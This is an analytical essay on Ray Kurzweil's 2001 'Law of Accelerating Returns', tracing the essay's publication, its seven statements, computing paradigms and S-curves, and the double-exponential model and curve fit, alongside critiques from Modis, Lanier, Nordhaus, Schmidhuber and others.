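# Ray Kurzweil's 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns"

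## What the essay argues and where the argument came from

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially because people build each generation of it with the tools of the one before, and that the pace of improvement is itself increasing. He concluded that machines would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. Next, he expected what he called the Singularity, which is technological change so fast that it would break the continuity of human history. The essay is long and ranges over consciousness, the stock market, and the search for extraterrestrial life, but nearly all of it depends on this argument about growth.

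Kurzweil was an inventor before he began making forecasts. By 2001 he had developed software that could read print in any typeface, a reading machine for blind people and a commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition system. In *The Singularity*, a talk on the website Edge, he traced his interest in the future to that work.

The text reached the public in stages. On 22 February 2001, Kurzweil's company launched a website, KurzweilAI.net, at the TED11 conference in Monterey, California. Its press release, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), listed among the site's contents a précis of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Singularity Is Near* (published in 2005). Two days later, Molloy (2001) copied the précis into a mailing list post, *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, in case it disappeared from the net. That copy matches the essay almost word for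 word, including the seven statements of the law. KurzweilAI.net published the complete article on 7 March 2001, according to the 2004 reprint of *The Law of Accelerating Returns* in a volume on Alan Turing, though Kurzweil's own site now dates it to January.

### Three kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays fixed. In double exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

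| Period | Linear (add 2) | Exponential (double) | Double exponential (square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 4,294,967,296 |

After one period nobody could tell the three apart. In the last column the number of doublings per period goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, yet the quantity is finite at every date. (Kurzweil's figures for computing are far tamer than this: the doubling time falls from three years to one over most of a century.)

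The word "accelerating" can mislead because even ordinary exponential growth accelerates. The amount added increases each period (2, then 4, then 8), while the growth rate stays constant, at 100% per period in this example. Kurzweil also makes the stronger claim that the growth rate itself rises, which evidence of exponential growth does not automatically support.

His favourite illustration is an old story about plain doubling. The inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor starts to take notice. By the 64th square the total is 18 million trillion grains. At ten grains per square inch, the rice fields would cover the Earth twice over, oceans included. Kurzweil placed the computing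 of 2001 at the start of the second half of the board, slightly more than 32 doublings after the first programmable computers of the Second World War.

Every square on the chessboard doubles the one before it, so the second half is not mathematically special. Which square computing has reached depends on where one starts counting. Kurzweil's data go back to 1910, with a doubling every three years, which would add about a dozen squares. Still, the story is right that people tend to notice growth only once the numbers are large. In the 1980s, the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public missed it. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, also a factor of four, and the impact was plain to see.

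### The forecaster's mistake

Kurzweil argues that long-range forecasts go wrong because forecasters assume progress will continue at its present pace. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasts it with the "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself keeps increasing. The mistake is easy to make because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil holds, the next ten years will bring about fourteen years' worth of progress at today's rate. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate will expect only ten, and could attribute an error of that size to luck. Over a century, the same forecaster will expect 100 years of progress when, by Kurzweil's estimate, 20,000 are due.

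Kurzweil had made much the same complaint a year earlier, at Partisan Review's *Knowledge and Information Technology Symposium* (2000). In the talk, which Partisan Review printed, he said that when people are asked about the next 25 years, they describe slightly sharper screens and slightly smaller computers. They imagine one or two rounds of improvement and no further progress.

The essay's main example is Kurzweil's reply to a Nobel laureate who told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the 2001 rate of progress, but said that because the rate was doubling every decade, the work would take only 25 calendar years. With steady doubling, 25 years would bring only 67 years' worth of progress, and the full hundred would take about 30. His estimate was therefore slightly optimistic, unless the doubling time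 is also shrinking, as he believes it is.

A larger difficulty is that the calculation treats "a year of progress" as a quantity that can be added up, and assumes that the pace has been doubling. Kurzweil writes that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, took nearly the opposite view in *The Reality Club*, a set of replies on Edge. He thought that progress affecting human life had been faster in the nineteenth century. At the start of that century, crossing the American continent took an expedition, and by 1869 there was a railroad. In 1815 armies fought the battle of New Orleans after the war was over, and by 1870 there was a transatlantic cable. Both men are comparing lists of inventions, and neither gives a unit for measuring progress.

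The contrast between the two views also explains the essay's opening joke, which promises readers $40 trillion for understanding the essay. Kurzweil estimated that share prices should triple if investors gave up the linear outlook, which would add $40 trillion to equity markets then worth about $20 trillion. The promised sum is the combined gain for everybody. He says the factor of three comes from his models but does not show the calculation.

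### The law and the argument built on it

Kurzweil states the law in seven points. The first two are that evolution uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially, and that the "order" of the accumulated information, meaning how well it fits a purpose, increases. Third, the "returns" of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, also rise exponentially. Fourth, a process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, and this second feedback loop makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially. Fifth, biological evolution is one such process. Sixth, technology is another, which grew out of biological evolution once a technology-creating species had emerged. Seventh, any single method, or paradigm, such as shrinking transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth until its potential runs out, and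 then a different method takes over and growth continues.

Neither machine intelligence nor the Singularity appears among the seven. Kurzweil needs further steps to reach them, and the whole argument goes roughly like this.

1. Evolution feeds on its own products. Kurzweil has real cases, such as DNA as a record of designs that worked, and computers that help engineers design computers. Those are observations. That the feedback makes growth exponential is an assumption. Suppose each generation of tools improves on the last by 100%, then 50%, then 33%, then 25%. Every generation still builds on its predecessor, yet capability goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a straight line.
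2. Technology is an evolutionary process in the same sense as life. This is an assumption, and close to a definition. Kurzweil's reason for it, in the talk in Partisan Review, is that people remember their tools and hand them down, so that each generation can make the next set with them. Without this step, billions of years of biology tell us little about computers.
3. New paradigms take over when old ones run out. For computing this is an observation about the past, where Kurzweil counts five paradigms since the 1890 census. For the future it is an assumption.
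4. Growing resources raise the growth rate. Kurzweil observes that spending on computing has grown. He infers double exponential growth from it by way of a few equations, which he compares with data on 49 machines.
5. Machines therefore pass human intelligence. This is an inference with an extra assumption inside it. Kurzweil grants that hardware to match the brain is "necessary but not sufficient", and his most favoured route to the software is to scan the brain and copy its design.
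6. The Singularity follows. Again an inference, on the assumption that smarter machines will speed up technology in general and go on improving themselves.

If steps 1 to 4 all hold, they show only that computation will become very cheap. The argument also depends on step 2 more than its length suggests. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Jaron Lanier sees scattered exponential processes in the history of life, each local and bounded, while Kurzweil sees them all converging on one point in time. If Lanier is right, there is no single process to extrapolate, and fast growth in one place is weak evidence about growth elsewhere.

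In Kurzweil's account, money drives the process on the technological side. At his speech recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version brought in more sales. The previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and the company could not give away the one before that. This bears on a common criticism of Kurzweil. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) classes him as a "strong transformationalist", someone who holds that technology will inevitably transform humanity, and argues that he came to treat his law as a purpose built into the universe. There are some grounds for this, since the 2001 essay calls evolution the purpose of life. But in the same passage Kurzweil denies that destiny is a basis for his predictions, and none of the six steps uses it. His word "inevitable" is harder to defend, because competition gives firms an excellent reason to look for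 a sixth computing paradigm but cannot guarantee that one exists.

### The Law of Time and Chaos

Kurzweil set out the "law of accelerating returns" two years before the essay, in the first chapter of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as one part of a broader Law of Time and Chaos. Under the broader law, he wrote, the time between "salient events" in a process grows or shrinks with the amount of chaos. By salient events he meant those that change the nature of the process or strongly affect its future, and by chaos he meant the quantity of random events that matter to the process.

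Two sublaws follow. Under the Law of Increasing Chaos, chaos grows exponentially and the time between salient events lengthens. The main example is the universe, which changed its nature several times within the first second, then took hundreds of thousands of years to form atoms and about a billion to form galaxies. Under the Law of Accelerating Returns, order grows exponentially and the time between salient events shortens. The example is evolution, which took billions of years for its first steps, tens of millions for the major shifts of the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared) and only hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*.

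The idea of a law of acceleration is older than Kurzweil's essay. Fisher and Severini trace one to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which has not happened. A speaker at the 2000 symposium in Partisan Review noted that Adams had also explained the acceleration by saying that the more people know, the easier they find the next step. This explanation closely resembles the first of Kurzweil's seven statements.

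Kurzweil's 1999 argument relied heavily on order, which he carefully defined as information that fits a purpose, measured by how well it fits. This requires more than the absence of randomness, since the string 010101 is perfectly regular but carries no information after the first couple of digits. Order also differs from information, because doubling the size of a phone book adds data but no deeper order. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) kept this definition but replaced the phone book with a recording of radiation from space. He added that a better fit can come from simplification, as when one theory ties together several that had seemed unrelated.

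The 2001 essay drops the cosmic half of the scheme, including the Law of Time and Chaos and the slowing universe. Chaos remains only as the source of the variety that evolution draws on, such as mutations and shifting market conditions. Order still appears in the law's second statement, but the essay puts more emphasis on returns. The earlier book placed returns at the end of the chain, as the valuable products of evolution, while the essay measures them in units such as calculations per second for $1,000. The essay also gives the second level of growth, in which success attracts resources and resources raise the growth rate, its own statement within the law.

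### Whether anyone can measure order

An exchange at the symposium makes the shift toward returns look sensible. Edward Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, told Kurzweil that he found the book's opening more startling than its later discussion of intelligent machines. Rothstein, who had written a book on music and mathematics, was struck that the rate of change seemed to depend only on the relationship between order and chaos, not on any particular material or invention. If that could be formalized, he said, it would change how we have to think about technology.

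Kurzweil did not formally define order. In his reply in Partisan Review, he conceded that defining order in biological evolution was "not necessarily trivial", but said that anyone who looks will see increasingly intricate entities. But intricacy cannot measure order if a simpler solution can have more order than a complicated one.

To claim that order grows exponentially, Kurzweil needs a scale on which one thing can have twice as much order as another, and a ranking doesn't provide one. For example, everyone might agree that, of four stages of evolution at equal intervals, each has more order than the last. Order then grows linearly if the stages are scored 1, 2, 3, 4, exponentially if they are scored 1, 2, 4, 8, and double exponentially if they are scored 2, 4, 16, 256. All three scales fit the ranking, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. The ranking itself is also doubtful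 when the purpose is survival, because bacteria, which appeared early in evolution, survive extremely well.

Kurzweil's definition of order works in narrow cases. His example is a program that evolves strategies for investing in the stock market. Its purpose is to make money, so one could measure its order in dollars and plot the result over many generations. But in *Information Technology Symposium*, Kurzweil wrote that progress in such simulations accelerates for a while and then levels off. He attributed this to the limited chaos inside a closed program. He argued that evolution on Earth is open to its surroundings, where the second law of thermodynamics keeps adding disorder, so he saw no danger of running out over the next century or two. That could be right, but it is a weak defence, because progress levels off in the one setting where order has a unit of measurement, and the unlimited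 growth is supposed to happen where order has no such unit.

Returns can be measured. Anyone with old price lists can check whether the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys has doubled. But such figures support only a claim about computing. Kurzweil connects order to returns by calling the growth of one a "correlate" of the growth of the other, and he never derives that connection. A chart of computer prices, however steep, therefore doesn't test the general law of evolution that he says causes the steepness.

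## How feedback and successive S-curves are supposed to keep growth going

Kurzweil explains the speed of growth by feedback, in which each stage of a process produces better methods that make the next stage quicker. Growth doesn't stop, in his account, because a new technology takes over when an old one nears its limit.

### Tools that make better tools

Kurzweil illustrates the feedback with DNA, computer-aided chip design and the Cambrian explosion, which settled the basic body plans of animals and so let organs such as the brain develop rapidly. He estimates that the first technological steps, such as sharp edges and fire, took tens of thousands of years, while a paradigm shift took a century or two by the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001.

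Chip design is the clearest of the three examples, because computing power is both the product and the tool. The Cambrian example is odder, because the evolution of new body plans more or less stopped afterwards instead of speeding up. Nearly all of today's animal body plans go back to about that time, and the rapid change shifted to other features. Whether evolution seems to accelerate therefore depends partly on which feature one follows.

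Better tools shorten the time between stages only if the next stage isn't too much harder. Suppose each stage doubles capability and lets engineers work twice as fast. If the next stage needs the same amount of work, it takes half as long. If it needs twice the work, it takes the same time, and capability grows exponentially. If it needs three times the work, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows despite the better tools.

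*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, estimated how much research it takes to keep improving computer chips. It divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. The density of transistors had kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Those researchers had far better computers than their predecessors, so the figure already includes any help from better tools, which was not enough to offset the growing difficulty.

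The fourth statement of Kurzweil's law, that a successful process attracts more resources, partly answers this. Better chips earned more money, the money paid for more engineers, and density kept doubling. But in that case much of the growth came from hiring, which is not the mechanism in his examples. An 18-fold rise in research effort over four decades is about 7% a year. Two more such rises would bring the industry's research effort to more than 300 times its 2014 level, and there aren't enough engineers for that growth to continue indefinitely unless machines take over the research.

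### Five paradigms of computing

In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve. Growth is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off as the method nears its limit and another begins its own S-curve. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade in which each S-curve is steeper than the one before. Equally steep curves would keep growth going without making it any faster.

His main evidence is the history of computing, in which he counts five paradigms.

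| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines used in the 1890 US census |
| Relays | The "Robinson" codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Separate transistors | Machines used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

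(The second example is muddled. Kurzweil credits the Robinson to Alan Turing and says that it cracked Enigma, but Turing's machines for Enigma were the bombes, and the Robinson attacked a different German cipher.)

Moore's law covers only the last row, so Kurzweil thinks that people who equate its end with the end of progress in computing are confusing one S-curve with the whole series. He finds similar series in communications and in magnetic storage, which depends on its own advances as well as on chips. On his communications charts, growth levels off as one paradigm runs out and picks up again with the next. This supports the idea of succession, but it also means that a successor can arrive late enough to leave a visible slowdown.

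### The sixth paradigm

In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits were the obvious successor. His model was the brain, whose connections are about ten million times slower than electronic circuits but operate in parallel in three dimensions. His leading example of a suitable material was nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. He wrote that one cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. His other candidates included optical, DNA, quantum and three-dimensional silicon computing.

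Moore's law didn't end on schedule, though it has slowed. In 2025 Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were both introducing a new generation of silicon transistors, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around thin stacked sheets. Chip designers have also looked for growth elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its Blackwell processor, which shipped in volume in 2025, has 208 billion on two pieces joined together, so each piece holds only 30% more than the H100. Nvidia made both processors with versions of the same manufacturing process, so the comparison slightly understates what the newest factories can do, but it shows how much of the increase came from adding silicon.

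So far, chipmakers have built in three dimensions mainly for memory. They now make flash memory with more than 300 layers of cells, and they stack about a dozen memory chips beside the processors used for AI. The transistors that do the calculating still sit essentially in one layer. Nanotubes remain in the laboratory. In 2019, the year Kurzweil had given for the end of Moore's law, a group at MIT built a working processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, while commercial silicon chips had billions of transistors.

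Kurzweil was right about the direction but wrong about the timing and the favoured material. Whether the sixth paradigm has begun depends on what counts as a paradigm. In 2012 he said it had, because makers of memory and image sensors were already stacking chips. But stacking flat silicon chips looks more like an extension of the fifth paradigm than a replacement for it. If every useful extension counts as a new paradigm, the prediction that one will appear is hard to get wrong.

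His critics were no more accurate about the date. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors in Intel's processors and expected that number to grow at most eightfold. Intel's largest chip then had about 3 billion transistors, which puts the limit near 25 billion. Each half of a Blackwell processor has about four times that limit.

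### Whether a successor has to arrive

Kurzweil treats the four successful changeovers between his five paradigms as instances of a law, in which the exhaustion of one method brings on the next. The dates suggest a less orderly process. He dates the transistor to around 1947 and the integrated circuit to around 1958, so the transistor existed before vacuum-tube computers were on sale, and the integrated circuit arrived while transistor computers were still new. Because the successors were available early, these cases are weak evidence of what happens when an industry reaches a limit with no successor ready.

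Four successes are also a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for cases where one knows only the track record, gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next changeover will succeed and a 5 in 9 chance that the next four all will. Engineers know much more than the track record, but the history alone makes the next changeover probable and gives a century of them little better than an even chance.

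The sample is also biased, because computing is famous for its continued growth. In passenger aviation, by contrast, jets replaced propellers, and by about 1960 airliners cruised at roughly 900 kilometres an hour. The next paradigm, supersonic flight, arrived but was too expensive to replace subsonic jets, and passengers today fly no faster than they did around 1960.

Kurzweil would probably answer that aircraft aren't an information technology. In a 2012 comment printed with Modis's chapter, he dismissed examples such as car accidents and nuclear power on the same grounds, describing the law as a claim about the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. The 2001 essay applies the law to "all of technology". The 2012 version is narrower and easier to defend, but it no longer follows from a general account of evolution, since aircraft designers also learn from earlier aircraft.

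After the writer Kevin Kelly criticised his charts, Kurzweil (2006) agreed in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that anyone extending an exponential trend must look beyond its track record and check that the paradigms to support it are "available and will not saturate". This seems right, and it means that the evidence for future growth has to come from the engineering of particular candidates, such as nanotubes, not from the law alone.

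### Rabbits and resources

The classic objection to any exponential forecast is that growth uses up a resource it depends on. Rabbits released in Australia, for example, multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is its own order (information that fits a purpose), which grows with each stage. The other is the variety that chaos supplies, which for him includes mutations, human ingenuity and changing markets.

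But the rabbits ran out of grass, not mutations. The chip industry needs electricity, factories and engineers, which an abundance of ideas doesn't automatically provide. The reply does have some force, because a better design gets more computing out of the same silicon, while a rabbit can do little to get more out of a field. Ingenuity can therefore push a limit back, but a large supply of variety doesn't tell us how far.

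Modis argues that a series of S-curves has a ceiling too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the small S-curves together formed a larger one. Kurzweil called this point irrelevant, but he accepts that physics puts an ultimate limit on computing. They disagree about how far away the ceiling is.

Modis estimates that the ceiling is close. In a standard S-curve, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. The curve is almost identical to an exponential at first, and the gap between them reaches 15% only when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling. A process that still looks exponential therefore has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it. To set an upper limit, Modis assumes that nothing can have a serious impact on society until it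 reaches about a tenth of its final size. From this and a few historical cases, he concludes that at most a 14-fold increase remains.

That assumption fails for chips, because computers were already transforming offices and communications in 2000, when a leading Intel processor had about 42 million transistors, little more than 1% of the 2012 figure. Without the assumption, the early part of a curve is almost no help in predicting its ceiling. For example, when Modis fits an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, it flattens out during this century, but when he uses data since the time of Christ, the ceiling is 1,750 billion people, around the year 2700.

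Kurzweil puts the limit much further off. In the essay he says that computing won't approach the limits of matter and energy this century, though it will within a couple of centuries. In his 2012 reply he wrote that a "trillions fold" improvement was still to come. A trillionfold improvement is only 40 doublings, which would last until about 2052 at the one doubling a year that Kurzweil reports for computing. He may have meant the phrase loosely, as his other projections need much more improvement than that, but the faster growth is, the sooner it reaches even a distant limit.

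### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil combines the two mechanisms in a single measure, the paradigm-shift rate, which is his name for the overall pace of technical progress. He says this rate doubles every decade, and from that he derives his figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

The number comes from counting in whole decades. If the rate starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it reaches 2 at the end of the first decade, 4 at the end of the second and 1,024 at the end of the tenth. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its final value only at the end of the decade. If the rate rises continuously, as 2^(t/10) after t years, the total is (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years.

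| Rate used for each decade | Progress over the century | Time needed for 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rate | 20,460 years | 25 years |
| Continuously rising rate | about 14,800 years | about 30 years |
| Opening rate | 10,230 years | about 34 years |

The first row also explains Kurzweil's claim that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years. The first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and five more years at a rate of 8 supply the remaining 40. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, keeps both large figures but doesn't use the same count for shorter periods. He says that the next twenty years of progress will take 14 calendar years and the twenty after that will take seven. Under the closing-rate count, the first twenty would take ten. His short-range figures are close to the continuous count, which gives about 12.5 and 6.6 years.

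The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of two at most, but the doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead of every ten, continuous growth would produce about 900 years of progress in the century, far fewer than 20,000. Finding the right doubling time would require measuring the rate of progress in the past.

### What a year of progress measures

The natural way to measure acceleration is to list the great turning points of history and see whether they come closer together. Modis pooled 302 events from 15 timelines, starting with the Big Bang, and grouped them into 28 milestones, which crowd together towards the present. He says that Kurzweil used his data for a central graph early in the 2005 book.

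Modis acknowledges that one timeline came without dates, which he added himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. To calculate the amount of change from the spacing of milestones, he assumed that all milestones were equally important and that importance equals the change introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A shorter gap then means a larger change by definition. An exponential fitted to the results predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. In 2012 Modis could find no candidate for the 2009 milestone. His S-curve put the next milestone in 2033.

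At the end of the chapter, Modis raises the more basic doubt that there may have been no acceleration at all. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and the further back they look, the fewer events they remember as important. When someone told him that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anybody would have heard of it in a thousand years.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the same objection in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, after first building such a pattern himself. He arranges human history so that each interval is half the one before, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer, with the intervals converging around 2040. He then warns that he may be biased, since he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see that date. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have found an equally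 convincing pattern. Printing reached the West around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge in 1540.

Schmidhuber's explanation is that people and societies give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past. Suppose that important events have always happened at a constant rate, but a history book covers ten from the last century, ten from the two centuries before it and ten from the four before those. The average gaps are then 10, 20 and 40 years, so the pace of events appears to rise steadily and always peaks in the reader's own time. Combining many lists of events does not remove this effect if all the lists' authors are contemporary, as Schmidhuber says Kurzweil's historians are.

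Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, partly answers the objection. He now uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, the latest being the emergence of AI in 2023, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. He argues that events of the highest importance are unlikely to be forgotten, especially since the Renaissance, the period that most affects his forecast. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address how events are grouped into milestones. His earlier list puts the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, well over a century apart, in one milestone, but puts the automobile and the transistor, about half a century apart, in separate ones. A historian in the year 3000 might well put both inventions in the same milestone.

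Kurzweil's 2012 comment on Modis deals with S-curves and does not address the choice of milestones. His reply to Kelly comes closer to addressing it. Kurzweil rejects attempts to extend the milestone charts into the future, because the charts plot time on a logarithmic scale, and says that their only purpose is to show that paradigm shifts have accelerated. This answers the charge that he predicts infinite progress on a definite date, but not the objection to the acceleration itself, which is that selective memory would produce the same charts from a constant rate of change. Comparing lists from different periods would help to distinguish the two explanations. If memory is responsible, the milestones in a list drawn up in 1900 should cluster just before 1900.

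## Why the growth rate itself is supposed to rise: the equations and the computing data

For computing, Kurzweil put his argument into equations and compared the result with a long series of measurements. He measured price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in constant dollars. He had to explain both why it grows exponentially and why its doubling time kept shrinking.

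### From feedback to a double exponential

Kurzweil's model begins with V, the computing power per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = cW. He also assumes that better computers help engineers learn faster, so that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, or dW/dt = kV. Together these give dW/dt = kcW. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(kct), and both W and V grow at the constant rate kc.

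A constant growth rate cannot produce a shrinking doubling time, so Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too: N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now grows with the total computing power in use, which is spending multiplied by power per dollar, so dW/dt = kNV. Replacing V with cW and dividing by W gives the growth rate:

(dW/dt)/W = kcN₀e^(gt)

The growth rate is now proportional to spending. If spending doubles every decade, the growth rate doubles every decade and the doubling time halves. Writing a for kcN₀ and integrating gives a double exponential:

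W = W₀ exp[(a/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The 2001 essay sets up the same model but gives a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), where Ca to Cd are constants. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by a fixed percentage.

| Time | Total doublings if the exponent is t² | Total doublings if the exponent is 2^t |
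|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |

Kurzweil gave the right form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. The mistake did not affect his forecasts, because the curve he fitted to the data in 2001 was a true double exponential.

The choice of N matters more. Kurzweil assumes that spending grows exponentially, and the model turns this into exponential growth in the growth rate, so the second exponential comes from his assumption. If spending grew by a fixed amount each year, starting from zero, the same equation would give the t² formula that he printed by mistake. If spending levelled off, the result would be plain exponential growth.

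### Moravec's two objections

The roboticist Hans Moravec objected that the exponential growth of N was arbitrary. Kurzweil answers in the 2005 appendix that it describes what has happened. He writes that the economy has grown exponentially for at least a century, returning to its trend after every recession, and that the computer industry has grown even faster. That is a fair reason to use a growing N in a model of the past. But the equations leave out the fourth statement of his law, that success attracts resources, because their N depends only on time and not on how much computers improve.

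Moravec also objected that innovations multiply, whereas in V = cW each one adds a fixed amount. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer becomes four times as fast. Kurzweil agrees, and calls his own assumption conservative for that reason. But if V grows exponentially with W, knowledge in the model becomes infinite at a definite date instead of growing as a double exponential. Kurzweil rejects that outcome because matter and energy seem to be finite, and because the trends so far match a double exponential.

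The appendix also has a second derivation, which does not use N. Kurzweil argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n log n, and so adds a similar term for knowledge: dW/dt = W + W ln W. The solution is again a double exponential. However, his main reason for choosing that term is that it fits the data. Feedback proportional to W gives exponential growth, adding W ln W gives double exponential growth, and feedback proportional to W² makes W infinite in a finite time. The general idea that knowledge helps produce more knowledge is consistent with all three, so the case for double exponential growth has to come from the measurements.

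### Fitting a curve to 49 machines

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upward. He had been more cautious about this in 1999. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a flexible curve with five adjustable numbers, and saw a slight upward bend that might have had other causes. By 2001 the bend had become a finding, with this formula to describe it:

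log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 1900 the right-hand side is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little more than a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The slope of the curve gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2025.

To turn the curve into forecasts, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied that by 10 billion people to get a figure for the human race. With these figures, the formula reproduces all four of his dates.

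| Milestone | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Date from the formula | Date in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023.8 | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10^21 | 2037.6 | 2037 |
| The human race for $1,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 2049.3 | 2049 |
| The human race for one cent | 2 × 10^31 | 2059.6 | 2059 |

(The essay is looser elsewhere. It has $1,000 of computing matching a village of a thousand brains by 2030, when the formula gives about 140.)

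Kurzweil's dates hardly depend on his estimate of the brain's computing power, which is uncertain because nobody knows what counts as a calculation in a brain. The 2005 appendix uses 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and about 10^19 for one that reproduces the important details of every neuron. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, and around 2030 the formula has computing double in less than a year. Raising Kurzweil's estimate a thousandfold moves the first date from 2023 to 2032, and lowering it a thousandfold moves the date to 2014.

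This is a good argument, but it works only if growth is as fast as the formula implies. If computing doubled every two years, the same error would delay the predicted date by twenty years.

### A smooth curve or a few steps

Other researchers' data confirm that computing improved faster late in the twentieth century than early on, but they fit Kurzweil's smooth curve less well. For *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus assembled prices and speeds for 253 devices, going back to clerks adding columns by hand. He found that the cost of computing barely fell before the Second World War and then fell rapidly, with the break most likely in 1944. His regression also shows a significant speed-up from 1985. The middle column below shows how long the cost took to halve, calculated from his rates.

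| Period | Halving time from Nordhaus's rates (years) | Doubling time from Kurzweil's formula, mid-period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

On these figures, progress slowed for three decades after the war, then jumped. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Kurzweil's three-year doubling between 1910 and 1950 seems to be an average of a long flat stretch and the few very steep years that followed it. But the pre-war evidence is thin. Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three.

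In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) said that performance for a given price doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985 and every year after that. He attributed the last rate to hardware improving by 60% a year and software by 40%. With the 60% hardware improvement alone, performance for a given price would double in about a year and a half.

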